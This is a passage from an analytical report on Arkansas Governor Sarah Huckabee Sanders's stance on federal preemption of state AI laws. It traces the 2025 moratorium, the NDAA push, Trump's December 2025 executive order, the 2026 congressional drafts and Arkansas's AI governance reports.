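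Arkansas's laws support a limited version of her claim. A ban on realistic sexual images of children, or a right to sue over a copied voice, requires little of a company training a new model, so suspending either would hardly help it against a Chinese rival. A state law that made developers test models before release could delay them, and she doesn't explain in her essay how to decide whether such a delay would be worthwhile. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another critic of the moratorium, took the argument further than she did, telling The Texas Tribune that earlier policies favoring innovation, such as free trade agreements, "had consequences for the American people".

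### Agreement on protecting children

Sanders's opponents were most willing to give way on her main example, child safety. Sacks said that states could continue to regulate it. Trump promised in a November 2025 post, quoted in Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025), that a single federal standard would protect children. According to Tree of Woe's *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*, the legislative framework that the White House released in March 2026 would let states enforce bans on child sexual abuse material "even where such material is generated by AI". Cruz has gone beyond exemptions and proposed a federal ban on social media accounts for children under 13. Sanders wanted Congress to adopt protections like Arkansas's.

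The exemptions may be narrower than they sound. Arroyo notes that the December 2025 executive order told officials not to propose preempting state child-safety laws in drafting a bill for Congress. Pfefferkorn (2025) inferred from this that the executive branch should leave state laws on AI-generated abuse material alone. NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, objected that the exemption covered only the recommendations to Congress, not the order's measures against states. NEPC's reading is closer to the wording, though Pfefferkorn's may be a reasonable guess at what officials would do.

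The two sides also agree less when child safety means regulating how companies run their products. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* describes a 2026 bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, that would have made technology companies disclose more about how they protect consumers. Fiefia told NPR that the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a one-line memo, and that the bill never got a vote. A White House official said the administration had never told a state that it could not protect children. Unlike bans on abuse images, which don't affect the industry's ordinary business, disclosure rules for chatbots are close to what preemption's supporters want to stop.

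### Which should come first

The moratorium's supporters wanted to suspend state laws before writing national rules. The Consumer Technology Association said this would give Congress "the space" to write them. Sanders wanted state protections to stay in force while Congress worked. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, put this view more plainly. She told NPR that she disliked a patchwork of state laws and would welcome a strong federal law, "but until that exists" states had to keep their power to legislate. The Carnegie Endowment gave a practical reason for writing the federal rule first: working it out often helps lawmakers decide which state powers to remove.

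Obernolte's later work comes closer to meeting this objection. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It combined federal duties for the most powerful models with a three-year override of state laws on model development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They argued that a national standard was needed to extend protections across state lines, according to TechYes' *A new bipartisan framework could preempt state AI laws for three years* (2026). That is a good reply to Sanders, since Arkansas's laws do little for a child in a state without such laws.

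Writing both parts at once did not end the dispute. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet for advanced AI, but thought its preemption so broad that it would do more harm than good as written. Republicans who want a national law also disagree about what to put in it. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let companies ask regulators for exceptions to existing rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, whose governor signed Sanders's letter, told Semafor that she wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed.

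### A Democratic governor for the moratorium, an AI company against it

Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed one of the first broad state AI laws in 2024. When he signed it, he warned against a complex regulatory regime and urged a federal solution, according to the Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*. A year later he backed the House moratorium. His office said in a statement quoted by AEI that a patchwork of state laws "would leave consumers worse off overall", though CPR News' *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025) reported that he would have preferred a pause shorter than ten years. The moratorium would also have spared him a problem at home, where the legislature had just failed to agree on changes to Colorado's law. Polis and Sanders both wanted national protections,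 but Sanders, unlike Polis, was not willing to trust Congress to write them during a pause.

Like Sanders, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, opposed the moratorium, and he did so three weeks before she published her essay. Quartz quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument" that would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*.

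Anthropic then circulated a bill in Congress that was harder to reconcile with that request. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, it would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July.

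Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that preemption should be "scalpel-like" and should be given in exchange for a national policy stronger than individual states could achieve. He promised to revise the wording so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had said it required. That criticism seems right, because the draft let evaluators certify themselves.

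Amodei has since moved closer to Lummis's position. In a post of 7 December 2026, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) translated in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he conceded that the draft's preemption clause was too broad and said that federal rules should serve mainly as a floor. California could then still impose stricter rules on developers, which a16z wants to prevent. Every Arkansas law that Sanders cited would probably survive under either Anthropic's or a16z's approach.

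## Did she repeat the case when the federal push returned?

Sanders opposed preemption again in November 2025, in a social media post. When a reporter asked about the same plan about two weeks later, her office praised Trump's leadership on AI. It gave the same answer around the time Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, released within weeks of the Senate vote, the administration proposed taking broadband money from states whose AI laws it judged too burdensome. StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* noted in November that the administration had not yet done so.

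### The defense bill

Congress passes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. On 17 November, Scalise told Punchbowl News that House leaders wanted to use it to pass a new ban on enforcing state AI laws. Trump backed the idea the next evening. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," he wrote, citing investment, "Woke AI" and competition with China.

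By that Friday, Nusca had quoted Sanders's response: "Drop the preemption plan now and protect our kids and communities." The quoted sentence repeats her most prominent argument from June, the protection of children, but omits the founders, the laboratories of democracy, industry lobbying and China. Nusca wrote that Sanders, DeSantis, Hawley and others were accusing Trump of abandoning his base for Big Tech, but the words he quoted from her don't mention Trump or contain that accusation.

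In June, Sanders took care to oppose the moratorium without opposing the president, writing in her essay that the provision "was added by Congress" and would have "unintended consequences". That was much harder to do in November, when Trump himself was publicly asking for preemption.

The June letter's complaint about "burying" preemption in a larger bill applied at least as well to the new attempt, since AI rules for private companies have little to do with defense. This time Florida Governor Ron DeSantis made that complaint, calling the maneuver "an insult to voters". The complaint about unwritten federal rules applied less clearly, because House leaders had not settled on a text. According to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws*, the ideas under discussion that Thursday ranged from limited preemption to language copied from California's new AI law. The copied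 language would at least have given the country a federal rule.

The same Axios report named Sanders and DeSantis among the conservatives who would be "a tough sell", but the plan had bigger problems. Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said he would oppose it because the "four corners" had not agreed. The four corners are the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the responsible committee in each chamber, and the defense bill's managers usually want their consent before adding outside material. The Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* reported that members were wary of banning state laws before a national framework existed. Senate Democrats, whose votes the bill needed, were promising to block it.

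House leaders left preemption out of the final bill in early December. Scalise conceded that the NDAA wasn't the "best place" for it, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025), and said Republicans would look for another way. Sanders's post was further evidence that the party was divided, but Rogers and the Democrats could probably have kept the provision out without her.

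### A different answer to the same news site

In June, the conservative news site The Daily Signal quoted Sanders as saying that the budget bill "can't include a provision that strips states of their right to regulate AI". On 2 December, before the outcome was certain, the site's article *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) reported a reply from her office about the ban's return. Her office said that she "supports President Trump's leadership to unleash American AI dominance" and looked forward to working with his administration and others "to make sure we win the race against China and also protect Americans".

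Much of this wording resembles the governors' letter, which the Arkansas Governor's Office published in June. The signers endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to back a provision that would weaken the states' ability to protect their citizens. The December statement repeats the praise without the objection.

The statement doesn't endorse preemption, and Sanders could have agreed with all of it in June. It also doesn't specify who should "protect Americans", which was the whole dispute. The statement alone doesn't show whether she still opposed preemption, had changed her mind, or was raising her objections privately.

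### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed the order on Thursday 11 December. A president can't cancel a state law by decree, so he relied on lawsuits, federal money and a request to Congress:

- The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. Kelley Drye's *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* explains that it could argue that a law was unconstitutional, conflicted with federal law, or was unlawful in some other way.
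- The Commerce Department had 90 days to review existing state AI laws and identify those it considered onerous.
- States with such laws could lose access to BEAD money left over after the building of broadband networks. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- White House officials had to draft a bill for Congress that would set a national framework and preempt conflicting state laws.

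The task force had a weak legal position against most state laws. Those laws did not conflict with any broad federal AI statute, because none existed, so the task force would have to rely largely on constitutional claims, such as free speech or the burden on interstate commerce. The Supreme Court had rejected an interstate commerce claim in the 2023 pork case. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) predicted that the order would have limited practical effect in the short and medium term, and advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws.

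The threat to funding was more immediate but also open to challenge. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had objected to an earlier draft because the Senate had just voted 99 to 1 against tying broadband money to AI laws. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the administration should expect states to sue over the use of federal funds to influence their legislation. Even a state that expected to win could be cautious, because a lawsuit could delay money it had budgeted for.

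The order's exemption for child safety, Sanders's main example, covers only the draft bill for Congress and not the lawsuits or funding conditions, as NEPC objected. TIME's *How Trump’s Bid to Crush State AI Laws Splits His Own Party* was therefore too generous when it described child safety protections as outside the order's scope. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House said it wouldn't target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, but the administration could withdraw that assurance.

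This gap matters very little for Act 977, the Arkansas law against AI-generated child pornography that Sanders had used to alarm readers in June. The administration had no apparent reason to attack the law, and any defendant could already raise the most plausible constitutional objection to it, under the First Amendment. The order therefore posed almost no threat to it. Act 159, on the commercial use of a person's likeness, was somewhat more exposed because it also protects adults, but it too was an unlikely target.

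The order did conflict with Sanders's broader claim that Congress should not take away "the right of any state to regulate AI". Another Republican, the Texas state senator Angela Paxton, told TIME that she appreciated the exemption but that Texas also wanted to protect consumers, privacy and infrastructure. She worried about the executive branch attacking statutes because officials "don't like your state law".

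Sanders's spokesperson, Sam Dubke, gave Axios the same statement about Trump's leadership that her office had given The Daily Signal nine days earlier. Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025) accurately grouped her with DeSantis and Utah Governor Spencer Cox as governors who had "previously spoken out" against preemption. It also reported that the White House had asked several Republican governors for their views on an order, but its sources did not say which ones.

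Other accounts overstated what she had said. The Daily Herald listed her among Republicans who argued that AI's "breakneck growth" could undermine the party's populist appeal. She had not argued in her essay or the letter that the industry was growing too fast, and in June she had called AI a "critical sector" and wanted states to encourage its growth.

### How DeSantis, Cox and Griffin compare

DeSantis was the most persistent of the Republican governors. He did not sign Sanders's June letter, but on 18 November, the day Trump endorsed the NDAA plan, he called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech" and "federal government overreach". On 8 December, after Trump announced the coming order, DeSantis wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", though Congress theoretically could. Michigan Public (2025) quoted that post alongside one from Cox.

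DeSantis was also promoting legislation. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* described his proposed AI Bill of Rights, which covered parental controls, data privacy, the use of people's likenesses and harms from data centers. His objections to AI went well beyond Sanders's and included the electricity and water that data centers use. His disagreement with Trump continued into 2026, when the Washington Examiner's *Trump and DeSantis lock horns in GOP split over AI* described them as opposite poles of the party on AI, even though they had repaired their relationship after the 2024 primary.

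Cox came closer to Sanders in the number of statements he made. He had signed her letter in June, and on 11 December, hours before Trump signed the order, he said he preferred an alternative that did not bar state laws. He wrote that states "must help protect children and families" as the country extended its lead in AI. Dubke's statement had nearly the same two aims, but Cox specified that states should do the protecting. KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation* included him among several Utah Republicans who favored state-led regulation after Trump signed.

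Arkansas Attorney General Tim Griffin was a second prominent Republican opponent of the moratorium in the state, but his remarks don't show that he opposed the December order. TIME included him in its article on the order, but his comments came from a July interview and concerned the moratorium. He sympathized with people who didn't want to "kill the goose that laid the golden egg", then added that "we also need to make sure the goose doesn't attack us". Little Rock Public Radio (2025) reported that he had also warned states against regulating AI so heavily that they stifled innovation.

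| | On the NDAA plan, November 2025 | On the executive order, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | A post telling its backers to drop the plan | A statement supporting Trump's leadership on AI, with no position on preemption |
| DeSantis | A post on 18 November against removing states' authority | A post on 8 December denying that an order can preempt state laws |
| Cox | Already on record through the June letter | A post on 11 December preferring an order that did not bar state laws |

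Of the three, only Sanders opposed preemption in November and then took no public position on it in December. Counting bills would be less fair to her, because Florida and Utah hold general legislative sessions every year, while Arkansas devotes its even-year session to the budget and legislators need a two-thirds vote to take up anything else. The state's next regular session starts in January 2027.

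### The federal proposals of 2026

In early March 2026, Republican legislators in several states told Axios that they wanted to pass AI safety bills but feared angering the White House. According to *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (Axios, 2026), the administration's message was that states should hold back in almost all cases until Congress passed a federal framework. Sanders had rejected that approach in June 2025, arguing that states should not have to wait for Congress.

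Doug Fiefia, the Utah representative whose AI bill the White House opposed, was still making Sanders's argument about Congress. He told NPR that its members "not only will not act, they can't act". Fiefia, a former Google employee, said the opposition did not greatly surprise him because he had already heard about the administration's concerns.

The White House released its legislative framework on 20 March and urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that did not fit the administration's approach and to legislate on children, intellectual property and free speech. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reported that Republicans in Congress disagreed about AI's effects on voters and children and had no clear plan for passing a bill. The framework proposed federal protections alongside preemption and would have let states keep enforcing bans on AI-generated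 child sexual abuse material. This answered part of Sanders's case, but not her claim that states should keep a general right to regulate AI.

By June the White House was negotiating a trade in which it would support bills on children's online safety and deepfakes if Congress preempted some state AI laws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The proposed package included the Kids Online Safety Act. Blackburn, whom Sanders had thanked for defeating the moratorium, was leading the talks. After the December order, Blackburn had said she would work with Trump on a federal framework.

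That bill would be a significant concession to Sanders. After the Senate passed an earlier version in July 2024, she wrote urging its passage before the end of the year, calling it "a commonsense step in the right direction". But the bill regulates social media platforms, so it would not replace state rules on hiring software or on telling customers they are dealing with AI. In 2025, Sanders had combined the case for protecting children online with the case for states keeping their powers. The trade is good for protecting children but much worse for preserving state powers.

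The House draft that Obernolte and Trahan released the same month restricted the states less. Its three-year override applied to state laws on developing AI models, which none of the Arkansas laws in Sanders's essay regulated. The draft also imposed federal duties on developers, so it avoided the moratorium's main defect. Fortune reported "withering criticism" of the draft from prominent members of both parties.

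### AI in Arkansas's own government

Sanders's own work in early 2026 concerned how state agencies use AI. In June 2024 she had set up a working group, the AI and Analytics Center of Excellence, to recommend safe uses of AI in state government. It delivered its first report on 7 February 2025, according to the Arkansas Department of Shared Administrative Services' *Governor Sanders Receives Report from Arkansas AI and Analytics Center of Excellence* (2025). Sanders released a second, two-part report on 13 February 2026, though both parts are dated September 2025.

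The first part, the Arkansas AI & Analytics Center of Excellence's *AI in Arkansas Government Effectiveness* (2025), is about making government faster and cheaper. Its proposals include AI tools for state employees, better detection of improper payments in Medicaid and food assistance, and a single online portal for state services. It advises the state to deploy AI carefully, even if others deploy it first.

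The second part, the Arkansas AI & Analytics Center of Excellence's *AI in Arkansas Safety, Security, & Trust Report* (2025), recommends formal oversight of the state's AI projects. The Arkansas Governor's Office's *Sanders Receives AI Center of Excellence Effectiveness and Safety Report* lists the 2025 report's other main proposals, including a chief AI officer, evaluation of AI systems against federal technical standards, stronger cybersecurity and employee training. The aim is to reduce data leaks, algorithmic bias and misuse.

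Sanders said she had asked the group to improve services "while also strengthening protections for our citizens", which recalls her language from June 2025. But these protections are different because they bind state agencies and would not stop a private company from copying someone's voice or a criminal from making abusive images. They also avoid the conflict with Washington, because the December order exempted states' own use of AI from the preemption that officials were to propose.

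Nitin Agarwal, a University of Arkansas at Little Rock professor who served in the group, said its recommendations included guardrails "consistent with the White House AI Executive Order and America's AI Action Plan". The COSMOS Research Center, which he directs, republished his remarks. He may have meant an earlier order than the one on state laws, since the reports are dated September, about three months before that order.

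Arkansas later began recruiting its first chief AI officer, DeShong reported in *Arkansas Seeks Its First Chief AI Officer to Guide Strategy*. The officer will write rules for agencies' use of AI, keep an inventory of their AI projects and work with outside partners on transparency. The working group has finished its work, but the officer may convene others to help carry out its recommendations.
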